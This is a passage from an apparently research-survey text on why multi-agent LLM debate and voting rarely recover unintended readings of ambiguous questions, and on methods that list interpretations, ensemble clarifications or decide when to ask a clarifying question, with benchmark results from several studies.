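The car wash question is a clearer case of models from different companies sharing a misreading, although it is only one question. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models always recommended walking, so walking would have won every vote across all the models, whatever the other 20 chose.

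## Why debate rarely recovers a reading that nobody proposed

In a debate, unlike in a vote, each agent reads the others' reasoning and can change its answer. Debate could therefore correct a shared misreading if something in that reasoning pointed to the intended reading. Usually nothing does, because all the agents reasoned from the same misreading. Debate is more likely to help when the agents have to defend opposing answers, or when they debate whether the question is clear.

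### What an agent receives in each round

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) published the prompts for their debates among ten copies of a model. From the second round on, each agent received the question in its original wording, its own previous answer, and the other agents' final answers. It also received a shortened version of each agent's reasoning and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The prompt included an instruction to evaluate the others' reasoning carefully because it might be wrong, but no suggestion that the question might have another meaning.

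Suppose three agents debate the car wash question this way, and all of them first recommend walking. One writes that the walk takes two minutes, another that driving wastes fuel, and the third that a cold start wears the engine. In the second round, an agent can point out that walking 50 metres takes well under a minute, or that one short drive does an engine little harm. These corrections are reasonable, but all three agents still recommend walking. Since none of them has mentioned that the car needs to be at the car wash, they never have to defend leaving that out.

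A new reading can still come up by chance, since the program samples another response in every round. A stray detail might also prompt one. If one agent wrote that the user could drive home in a clean car, another might notice that the car had never left the driveway. But the prompt now contains several responses that fit the first reading, which probably makes a different one less likely than it was at the start.

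The confidence ratings are little help. After debating problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, agents running Qwen2.5-7B reported an average confidence of 97.9%, but only 56.1% of their answers were right. Their confidence was 2.4 percentage points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

### How other agents' answers reinforce a reading

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical account of this effect. They assume that a model infers a "concept" from its prompt, meaning the idea behind the text, and then writes a response that fits the concept. A reading of a question can be treated as one kind of concept. If an agent sees question $x$ and responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the weight it gives to concept $\theta$ is proportional to

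$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

where all the probabilities are the model's own. The first two factors determine what the agent would do alone, and the product is the influence of the other responses.

A model that assigns probability 0.95 to the 1967 film as the subject of the snake question puts the odds against the 2016 film at 19 to 1. Suppose that, by its estimate, the answer "Sterling Holloway" is nine times as likely under the 1967 reading as under the 2016 one, and the reverse holds for "Scarlett Johansson". Three responses naming Holloway then raise the odds to 19 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 13,851 to 1. If one of the three names Johansson instead, the odds are 171 to 1, so the agents favour the 1967 reading more strongly than before the debate even though they have seen the intended answer.

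This calculation treats every response as new evidence about what the question means. But the agents are copies of one model, all saw the same words, and none has any other information about the asker, so an ideal reader would leave the odds at 19 to 1.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero. They also prove that if enough responses point to the same concept, that concept alone determines the next response, regardless of the question. Both results hold in the limit of many agents or matching responses, whereas most debates have three to ten agents. The example above shows that three can already have a large effect.

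Estornell and Liu also prove that a debate's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. A model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that arise from the true concept, it rates some wrong concept as a better explanation of the wording. This definition doesn't quite fit the snake question, whose wording suits both films equally well. The model favours the 1967 film because of its general expectation, $P(\theta)$, so it may have no misconception in their sense. The other two theorems still apply, since they don't depend on which concept is true.

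The theory also assumes that once an agent has settled on a concept, its response depends on neither the question nor the other responses. It therefore can't easily account for an agent that keeps its reading but borrows a fact or a calculation from another agent, which is how debate solved Du and colleagues' download problem. The theory explains how agents settle on a reading better than it explains how they correct mistakes within one.

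Estornell and Liu propose diversity pruning, which passes on only the responses that differ most from one another. They prove that this makes a debate less likely to converge on a misconception shared by at least half the agents. It could also protect a reading that one agent had proposed. But among the nine snake answers in the first section, the one that differs most names Jim Cummings, which is a factual mistake about the 1967 film. Pruning would keep that mistake and still not produce an answer about the 2016 film.

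### Why discussion alone doesn't raise expected accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasoning. Each agent has a weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ for every possible answer $k$, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. A debate then proceeds as follows:

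1. Each agent gives an answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs.
2. Each agent counts the answers it can see, including its own.
3. It adds those counts to its weights and answers again.

Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 for the intended answer and 7 for the answer to another reading of the question, so each agent's belief in the intended answer is 30%. The table shows what can happen after one round in which every agent sees all three answers.

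| Agents that gave the intended answer | Probability | Belief in the intended answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 46.2% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 30%. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round, so the belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. In any one debate the belief can move towards the intended answer or away from it, but on average it doesn't change.

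If the intended reading starts in the minority, debate therefore leaves it there on average. In this example, even the most favorable first round leaves belief in it below one half. If the intended answer starts with no weight, no agent ever gives it, so its count never rises. Choi and colleagues' equations require every weight to be above zero, but a tiny weight has almost the same effect as zero. With a weight of 0.01 out of 10, the chance that any of the three agents gives the intended answer in the first round is about 0.3%.

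This model's main weakness is that it leaves out argument. If a correct explanation is more persuasive than a wrong one, beliefs should move towards the truth, and debate would then be worthwhile. Choi and colleagues found evidence that this rarely happens. They tested five agents on seven benchmarks and compared a simple vote on the agents' first answers with nine debate set-ups, which differed in the number of rounds and in which other agents' answers each agent could see. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best debate set-up 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did score higher on some individual benchmarks. On professional medicine, for example, Qwen's best debate set-up scored 81.6% and the vote 79.4%.

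Choi and colleagues improved debate by helping correct answers survive from one round to the next. This could rescue an outvoted reading if the system had some way of recognising it as correct, but it could not recover a reading that no agent proposed.

### Experiments on debates that start badly

None of the three experiments below recorded how agents interpreted the questions, so they show only how debate handles wrong answers in general. Shared misreadings could account for some of those answers, but nobody has counted how many.

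#### Debate compared with working alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether agents benefit from one another's reasoning or just from a second attempt. Teams of ten identical agents answered over three rounds and then voted. In the self-correction condition, each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others. In another, the agents saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the teams' final accuracy on GSM-Hard and on MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

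| Benchmark | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

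Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama were too small to be statistically reliable. The largest gap, for Ministral on GSM-Hard, is also doubtful because responses were limited to 350 tokens. In a separate check on MMLU-Hard with the same limit, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate led Ministral to write responses that hit the limit before reaching the final answer.

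They also recorded the share of questions for which at least one of the ten agents had the right answer, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether debate produces new answers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's share rose from 39.7% in the first round to 64.5% in the third with debate, and to 70.3% with self-correction. Llama's rose from 45.3% to 48.7% with debate and to 54.7% with self-correction. Correct answers that no agent had given at first appeared in later rounds, but more of them appeared when the agents worked alone. The first prompt limited the working to four lines, so much of the gain probably came from retrying long arithmetic. A second attempt is less likely to correct a misreading, because the agent is rereading the same words.

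Agents converged quickly even when they saw few others. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that each saw two others gave the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when each saw all nine others. This measure doesn't show whether the agents were following the majority or were convinced by its reasoning.

#### Mixed groups of models

Debate can lower accuracy even among different models, which might be expected to contribute different readings. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three, some mixed and some made up of identical models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds, and the researchers compared votes taken before and after. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K.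 Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but the drop on CommonsenseQA is consistent across groups.

Debate could also help mixed groups, and one with a copy of each model improved by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K. But Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents often give up correct answers in response to others' reasoning, so a variety of models isn't enough if the one with the right answer changes its answer.

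Ambiguity may have contributed to the losses on CommonsenseQA. One of its questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". Any of these seems defensible, so some of the changes scored as errors may have replaced one reasonable answer with another.

#### Debates in which most agents start wrong

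Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, separated out the questions that at least two of the three agents first answered wrong. They call this a shared misconception, but their test includes questions where the wrong agents disagreed and others where the third agent was right. The test is therefore easier, on average, than a debate in which every agent has the same wrong reading.

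On questions where most agents started with a wrong answer, ordinary debate with Qwen2.5-7B reached the right one 17.65% of the time in economics and 17.42% in engineering. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, all three debate methods that Jin and colleagues tried scored below 10% in economics. That last figure comes from a small sample. Ordinary debate got about 45 of the 211 questions in the full economics test wrong, and since it corrected fewer than 10% of the questions where most agents started wrong, there were at most about 50 of them.

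Jin and colleagues measured how often a wrong agent switched to the right answer from one round to the next in their own version of debate. When the confidence labels were removed, making the method closer to ordinary debate, wrong Qwen3-8B agents switched 52.4% of the time on hard mathematics problems but only 3.3% of the time in economics. An agent can check a derivation line by line, and a mistake often leads to a contradiction. A wrong assumption about an economics question may not contradict anything else in the answer, and the same is true of an unintended reading.

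Jin and colleagues' version of debate adds records of earlier debates, including whether each agent turned out to be right. An agent retrieves similar cases and uses them to judge how far to trust the others. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the difficult economics questions from 17.65% to 29.41%. The improvement depends on information from outside the current debate, since the outcomes came from the benchmarks' answer keys. Such records could help with ambiguous questions if they included what earlier askers had meant. But if the answer keys were based on one reading throughout, the agents would learn to prefer it even more strongly.

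These three experiments mainly used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading models. Bertalanič and Fortuna found even more convergence on the majority answer in a preliminary test of a 32-billion-parameter model, but one model is weak evidence about current models.

#### Agreement on an answer for different reasons

Even when agents interpret a question differently, the last round of debate may not show it. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) compared the reasoning of agents that chose the same answer to a medical question. In their main example, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible explanations of how the drug works. On 499 questions from the medical benchmark MedThink-Bench, one round of debate reduced the share of contradictory steps from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the agents' reasoning also became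 slightly less similar in meaning. The drop is uncertain because the comparison left out questions on which no two agents agreed, and counting those questions as contradictory reverses it. An evaluator looking for signs of a second reading should therefore start with the first round.

Wang and Yang then required agents to support each claim with a medical fact and to say whether they agreed with specific claims by other agents. The agents' reasoning became much more similar. But an agent can only dispute a claim that someone has written down, and agents that share a reading rarely state it as a claim.

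### Expert roles and overlooked clauses

The best example of a debate correcting a unanimous misreading comes from law. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a statement followed from an article of Japan's Civil Code. Three agents with different expert personas discussed each case before deciding.

Article 102 provides that if a person with restricted legal capacity acts as someone's agent, nobody can cancel the act on grounds of capacity. It makes an exception when that person is the legal agent of another person with restricted capacity. The statement described this exception. Working alone, the model answered "No" in all three runs, and its reasoning covered only the main clause. In the debate, the first agent cited the exception, the other two agreed, and the group correctly answered "Yes".

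Nguyen and colleagues attribute such successes to agents examining different parts of the text. However, the agents all read the same passages under different personas, and the first agent found the exception before reading any other agent's response. In their other published example of a corrected failure, the first agent also gave the full answer in its first turn. The personas or the changed prompt may have brought out the better reading, but the discussion didn't. Testing the same personas without discussion would have settled this.

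The overall results are mixed. The table compares self-consistency with the better of two debate methods, averaged over three years of test questions.

| Model | Self-consistency | Better debate method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 68.5% |

Self-consistency used only three samples at a temperature of 0.1, where samples barely differ, so this was a weak test of voting. The gains for the first two models are still large enough to suggest that personas, discussion or both can help.

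Debate can also spread a misreading. Article 136(2) allows a person to waive the benefit of a deadline, "provided, however, that the waiver may not harm the other party." The statement the agents judged was that the benefit cannot be waived when the waiver would harm the other party. The first agent took the article and the statement to mean the same thing, and every later agent agreed. The answer in the key is "No", because the article limits the effect of a waiver but doesn't forbid it. The agents' reading is easy to defend in English, and no agent mentioned the other reading.

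Every method failed on between 17% and 24% of the questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of these required legal knowledge that wasn't in the text. Agents can't get that knowledge through more discussion, just as they can't learn which film someone has seen that way.

### Debaters who must defend opposing answers

In the adversarial debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. If the rules assign the debaters different answers, the second answer doesn't have to arise by chance. A debater assigned "Scarlett Johansson" has to bring up the 2016 film to defend that answer.

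The assigned answers have to depend on different readings, though. If the debaters receive "Sterling Holloway" and "Jim Cummings", they will argue about the cast of the 1967 film. To choose a pair of answers that depend on different films, someone would already have to know about both films. It might be safer to have one debater defend the answer "Sterling Holloway" and the other attack it. The second debater could then win with any objection, including that there is another film.

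There is some evidence that arguing for a different answer exposes ambiguity. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics puzzles, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. While preparing the wrong side's arguments, the researchers found that several promising questions were underspecified and that another answer could reasonably be defended. They regarded this as a defect and looked for questions with only one correct answer, so the debates don't show how a judge would handle the ambiguous ones.

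A different problem in the same debates was that a dishonest debater could switch between two meanings of a term. Suppose a debater wants to show that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. It claims that three primes lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first claim, it lists 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct under some meaning of "between", but the debater has counted 5 twice.

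The researchers' solution was cross-examination. An opponent can question a separate copy of the debater, which can't coordinate with the one in the main debate, and quote its reply to the judge. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means "greater than 5 and at most 10", the second claim is false, because 7 is the only such prime. This works because the debater chose the word and can be held to a meaning. When the original question is ambiguous, only the asker can say what it meant, and the asker isn't one of the debaters.

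Assigned positions also encourage bad readings. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models debate whether another model's response contained a mistake. In the competitive version, each debater defended an assigned verdict before a language model acting as judge. Four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than their better model did alone, on a measure that heavily penalises missed mistakes. Transcripts showed debaters misrepresenting what the task required and making overconfident claims. A judge in such a debate may hear a second reading, but it could be one that no reasonable person would adopt.

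Debates that aim for consensus can discard useful disagreements. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal judge who sees only the points that survive the search for agreement never does better than one who sees the full transcript, and does worse if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have changed the verdict. They got better results by asking debaters to add missing evidence, check each other's claims and admit weaknesses in their own. When a question is ambiguous, these instructions at least give an agent that has found a second reading a reason to mention it.

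Chen and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. That advantage disappears if both answers are correct under different readings. Two honest debaters could argue for the 1967 and 2016 films equally well, and the judge would still have to guess which film the asker meant. The judge would at least have reason to ask, if the rules allowed a response other than picking a winner.

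### Using debate to detect ambiguous requests

Another approach is to have models debate whether the wording is clear. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) tested this with instructions for a robot that moves coloured blocks and bowls, such as "place a few yellow blocks on the red bowl". One model, the leader, either declared the instruction clear or proposed a question to ask the user. Two other models agreed or objected, and the leader revised its proposal until both agreed or five rounds had passed. The table shows how often each arrangement recognised an ambiguous instruction.

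| Model | Working alone | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |

Mistral's improvement shows that other agents can point out an ambiguity that the leader missed. They had a good chance of doing so because the prompt included a direct question about whether the instruction was clear. But one of the agents checking Mistral's proposals was Gemma, which recognised 80% of the ambiguities on its own, so Mistral may simply have adopted Gemma's objections. No debate did better than Gemma alone, and Gemma did much worse when it needed two weaker models to agree with it.

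Davila and colleagues also wrote a clear version of every instruction, but they report results only for the ambiguous ones. A system that always asked for clarification would have scored 100%, so the figures don't show whether debate made the models better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones or just more inclined to ask. Some of the ambiguous instructions hardly needed clarification. One kind replaced "red" with "crimson" or "cherry-colored", although the only blocks on the table were red, yellow and green.

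## Methods that make answerers consider several readings

Sampling, voting and debate all start from the asker's original wording, so their answers tend to follow whichever reading the model is already most likely to use. Other methods have a model write out several readings or possible answers before choosing one. These methods can bring up the 2016 film when nine ordinary samples don't, but they can't show which film the asker meant.

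### Voting across interpretations

Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, tested a simple version on yes-or-no questions:

1. GPT-3.5 writes three interpretations of a question.
2. One model answers each interpretation, with an instruction to add relevant facts first.
3. The most common answer wins.

For comparison, three models from the same family answered one interpretation and voted. The questions came from the benchmarks BoolQ, StrategyQA (whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). Rosales and Miret judged 33% of a random sample from BoolQ to be ambiguous. The table gives their results for the GPT models.

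| Benchmark | Model | Original question | Vote across interpretations | Vote across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-3.5 | 54.89% | 72.63% | 77.31% |
| BoolQ | GPT-3.5-instruct | 60.58% | 66.27% | 77.31% |
| BoolQ | GPT-4 | 80.43% | 77.89% | 77.31% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5 | 58.86% | 64.89% | 68.03% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5-instruct | 60.17% | 52.27% | 68.03% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 74.89% | 69.69% | 68.03% |
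| PubMedQA | GPT-3.5 | 29.21% | 78.43% | 92.81% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-3.5-instruct | 42.02% | 99.78% | 92.81% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4 | 68.54% | 81.80% | 92.81% |

Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better than varying the model. On each benchmark, one model's interpretation vote beat the vote across models, and the same was true for three Llama models. But this compares the best of three results with a vote that includes two weaker models. The interpretation vote beat the model vote in only six of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and it beat asking the same model the original question in nine. GPT-4, the strongest model, did worse with interpretations on BoolQ and StrategyQA and better on PubMedQA.

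Some of the extreme scores probably come from the way the software extracted answers. It searched each response for words such as "yes" and "no" and counted any response with no match as wrong. Random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, so GPT-3.5's 29% on PubMedQA suggests that many of its direct responses contained no recognisable answer. A new prompt could raise that score just by changing the format of the responses.

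Llama 2's results on BoolQ are stranger. Its answers to the three interpretations scored 9.42%, 8.04% and 9.66%. A vote can be right only if at least one of the three answers is right, which can happen on at most 27.1% of the questions, the sum of the three scores. The reported score for the vote is 39.39%, so the vote must depend on some other rule, perhaps a default answer when the software found no match.

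The comparison also lacks a vote among three ordinary answers to the original question. Without one, nobody can tell how much of any gain came from the new interpretations rather than from the added facts or the extra attempts.

### Answering clarified versions of a question

A model's answers to several readings can also help measure how ambiguous a question is. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a method with two steps:

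1. Generate a set of clarifications, each of which removes the ambiguity when added to the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is "This country refers to the US."
2. Answer each clarified question several times and pool the answers.

The entropy of the pooled answers $Y$ to a question $x$ then splits into two parts, where $C$ is the clarification:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

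The mutual information $I(Y; C \mid x)$ measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received, and Hou and colleagues use it to estimate ambiguity. The other term is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification.

Suppose a model writes one clarification for each *Jungle Book* film and gives them equal weight. For the 1967 film, it names Sterling Holloway as the snake's voice 90% of the time and Jim Cummings 10%. For the 2016 film, it always names Scarlett Johansson. The pooled answers are 45% Holloway, 5% Cummings and 50% Johansson, with an entropy of 1.23 bits. The answers to the clarified questions have an average entropy of 0.23 bits, and the difference, exactly 1 bit, is the ambiguity. Another model might give the same pooled answers because it was unsure who voiced the 1967 snake. Clarifying the film wouldn't change that model's answers, so its ambiguity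 would be zero, but ordinary sampling couldn't distinguish it from the first model.

However, a model that writes clarifications only about the 1967 film also gets an ambiguity of zero, because the samples now all share one reading at the clarification step. The equal weights also come from the model and don't measure how many askers have each film in mind.

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, tested clarification ensembling with newer models. On AmbigQA, its AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones was 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.65 with GPT-5.4-mini. Semantic entropy, which uses only the spread of ordinary answers, scored 0.57 with GPT-4. On AmbiEnt, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, clarification ensembling scored 0.55 with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 with two Gemini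 models, which is close to guessing.

Their own method, ShaQ, first looks for phrases that could have more than one meaning and writes clarifications for each. Clarifying one phrase can also clarify another. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", learning that the man is a robber rules out a riverbank. ShaQ therefore averages each phrase's contribution over every combination of other phrases that a reader might already have clarified. On AmbiEnt it scored between 0.72 and 0.78, but on AmbigQA it did about as well as clarification ensembling (0.64 with GPT-5.4-mini). Finding the ambiguous phrase may help less when the difficulty is remembering a second possibility, such as another film.

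### Working backwards from possible answers

CircleClar, the method that Tang and colleagues built on their definition of a clarification, starts with answers and then looks for readings that fit them:

1. Ask the model six times for a list of every answer that could be correct under some reasonable reading. Combine the lists and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, ask the model to write a clarified question that has this answer and no other.
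3. Ask the model each clarified question ten times, without showing it the candidate.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears at least six times out of ten.

Here is how a run on the snake question might go. The responses are made up.

| Candidate | Clarified question | Ten new answers | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | Who voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*? | Holloway 9, Cummings 1 | Yes |
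| Scarlett Johansson | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film *The Jungle Book*? | Johansson 10 | Yes |
| Bill Murray | Who voiced the snake in Disney's 2016 remake of *The Jungle Book*? | Johansson 10 | No |
| Jim Cummings | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book 2*? | Cummings 10 | Yes |

The check correctly removes Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the remake. But it keeps Jim Cummings, the answer to a clarified question about the sequel. Most people wouldn't call the sequel *The Jungle Book*, so this clarification arguably changes the question. Tang and colleagues' definition rules out such changes, but the algorithm tests only whether the model gives the same answer again. A factual error that the model repeats consistently would also pass.

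Johansson's name appears in this run because the first prompt asks for every plausible answer. If all six lists had left her out, no later step could have added her. With four candidates, the run takes 50 requests to the model, not counting those that merge equivalent answers.

Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with clarification ensembling, 50 ordinary samples and a single list of plausible answers. They scored each method by how well it recovered the valid answers that the model could reliably give when shown disambiguated rewrites. The table gives average F1 scores on 100 questions, mostly from AmbigQA. The researchers had checked and corrected the rewrites and answers for these questions.

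| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary samples | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| One list of plausible answers | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| Clarification ensembling | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 |

With GPT-5.5, CircleClar did barely better than a single list. Its check mainly removes wrong candidates, and stronger models propose fewer of those. Clarification ensembling did best with GPT-5.5, but Tang and colleagues tuned its cut-off for each model and dataset to maximize its score, while CircleClar used the same cut-off throughout.

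### Checking whether candidate answers contradict each other

Lee and colleagues, who define an ambiguous question as one with conflicting valid answers, built a detector called ARCHIVE on that definition. A small classifier first picks out visibly incomplete questions such as "what is the". The remaining questions go through three steps:

1. A language model lists possible answers in five separate responses. ARCHIVE keeps up to ten different answers and fills any empty places with duplicates.
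2. Another model compares every pair and estimates whether one answer entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The results form a ten-by-ten grid.
3. A classifier uses the grid and the question to decide whether the question is ambiguous.

The grid shows that the answers to the question about the capital of Georgia contradict each other, while the answers to the one about the Colosseum don't. Counting the different answers alone would not reveal this difference.

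A made-up answer can also contradict the others, so Lee and colleagues trained ARCHIVE to give the same verdict when they replaced a duplicate with a false answer. A single false answer produces contradictions in one row and one column of the grid, whereas real ambiguity usually spreads them more widely. A rare reading could look like a false answer, however. If Johansson's name appeared once among nine entries for Holloway, that correct answer would produce the same pattern as a false one.

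In tests with Qwen2.5-14B on factual questions from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, ARCHIVE had an F1 score of 61.3 on ambiguous questions, compared with 50.9 for the best alternative. On the whole benchmark it scored 89.1, but about a third of those questions were visibly incomplete and easy to detect. On well-formed ambiguous questions it scored 65.9, even though the language model received relevant passages where available. ARCHIVE also needs labelled questions for training, and it outputs only a label, so another program would still have to write out the readings.

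### Listing readings in one response

When a model writes several readings in one response, it can use the earlier ones to generate a different one, which separate samples can't do. In Tang and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5, a single list included 69% of the valid answers on average, while 50 separate samples included 58%.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, had models list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", one interpretation applies the budget to both genres and another applies it only to thrillers. The answer to each is a matching database query.

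They trained Qwen3 4B, a small model with public weights, by reinforcement learning. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $P$ the set of answers the model gave, and $M$ the best one-to-one matching between them, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M} \text{sim}(p,a), \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M} \text{sim}(p,a)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two answers agree. On ambiguous questions the model earned more by covering more of the correct answers. On clear questions it lost reward for each unnecessary alternative. The training data needed only lists of correct answers, and nobody had to write out the interpretations.

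The table shows how often each approach found every correct answer to an ambiguous question. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, and Ambrosia contains requests for database queries. All the approaches used Qwen3 4B and gave answers without interpretations.

| Approach | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 10.6% | 0% |
| Ten separate samples | 18.7% | 0% |
| One list, without reasoning first | 14.6% | 0.8% |
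| One list, after reasoning about possible meanings | 35.8% | 2.3% |
| The same, after training | 61.8% | 71.8% |

Ten sampled answers to a database request never covered all its readings, which Saparina and Lapata attribute to the model settling on one interpretation. But only the prompt for the lists mentioned ambiguity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing answers in sequence. The third row suggests that a list alone helps this model little, and that most of the gain comes from reasoning about the meanings and from training.

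When the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote out its interpretations, it found every correct answer on 74.1% of ambiguous Ambrosia questions. GPT-5.4 did so on 16.0% at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 14.5%. Part of this gap comes from familiarity with the benchmark, since even ordinary fine-tuning on Ambrosia's training questions brought the small model to 58.8%. AmbiQT is a better test because none of the models had trained on its database questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning found every correct answer on 49.1% of them, compared with 9.1% for the fine-tuned model and 38.2% for a much larger Qwen model without either kind of training.

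The trained model still listed many unnecessary alternatives. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, only 40.7% of its answers matched the correct one, about the same as before training. Someone who asked a clear question would often have to sort through readings they didn't intend.

### Choosing among the readings

Listing every reading of a question doesn't identify the one the asker meant, and neither does voting over the list. Suppose a model has to say whether a red bell pepper is a fruit, and it writes a botanical reading, a culinary reading and a reading about where shops display peppers. The botanical reading gives "yes" and the other two give "no", so "no" wins by two votes to one. If the model had split the botanical reading in two and left out the shop reading, "yes" would have won. The result depends on how the model divided up the possibilities, whatever the asker meant.

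The missing information is the share of askers who mean each reading. Let $\pi_r$ be that share for reading $r$, and $c_r$ the probability that the model answers correctly once it has the reading. If each reading has a different answer, the best single answer is right with probability $\max_r \pi_r c_r$. If the model asks which reading the person means and gets a clear reply, it is right with probability $\sum_r \pi_r c_r$. The value of asking is the difference:

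$$\sum_r \pi_r c_r - \max_r \pi_r c_r$$

If 70% of people who ask the snake question mean the 1967 film and the model has the facts about both films, asking which film they mean raises accuracy from 70% to 100%. If 97% mean the 1967 film, asking adds only three percentage points. If the model has no information about the remake, asking doesn't improve its accuracy, although the user's reply could stop it from giving the wrong name.

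Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that "She's from Boston" rarely refers to Boston, Georgia. To estimate what askers usually mean, they matched each answer that AmbigQA's annotators had originally given to a reading of the question. They then measured how much a clarifying question and its reply helped GPT-3. Clarification raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally, and from 51.8% to 61.8% when readings were weighted by the annotators' answers. The gain was smaller with weighting because the model's first guess was already right much more often. The annotators were guessing what strangers had meant, so these weights are only a rough estimate for real askers.

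Context can show which reading a particular person intends. If someone has just said that they watched the remake, the model doesn't need to guess or ask which film they mean. Documents about the topic are less useful, because an article on each film would support both answers without showing which one the person wanted.

A model can also answer several readings at once, for example by naming both actors with their films, so the asker doesn't have to reply. This becomes unwieldy when a question has many readings. According to Saparina and Lapata, about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41. The approach also doesn't suit a program that must act on a single answer, such as one that runs a query and sends the result to a customer.

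### When to ask a clarifying question

The older models that Su and Cardie tested answered by default, even though most could recognise ambiguity when asked about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%).

If a model asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, many of its requests would be needless. GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 51.8% of the clear ones. At those rates, about a third of its requests would be needless in Su and Cardie's sample, where 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous, and about 73% would be needless if only 20% were ambiguous. Annotators overlook some readings, so GPT-4.1 may be right about a few of the questions labeled clear. But it also judged about 52% of the disambiguated rewrites ambiguous, so it clearly flags too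 many questions.

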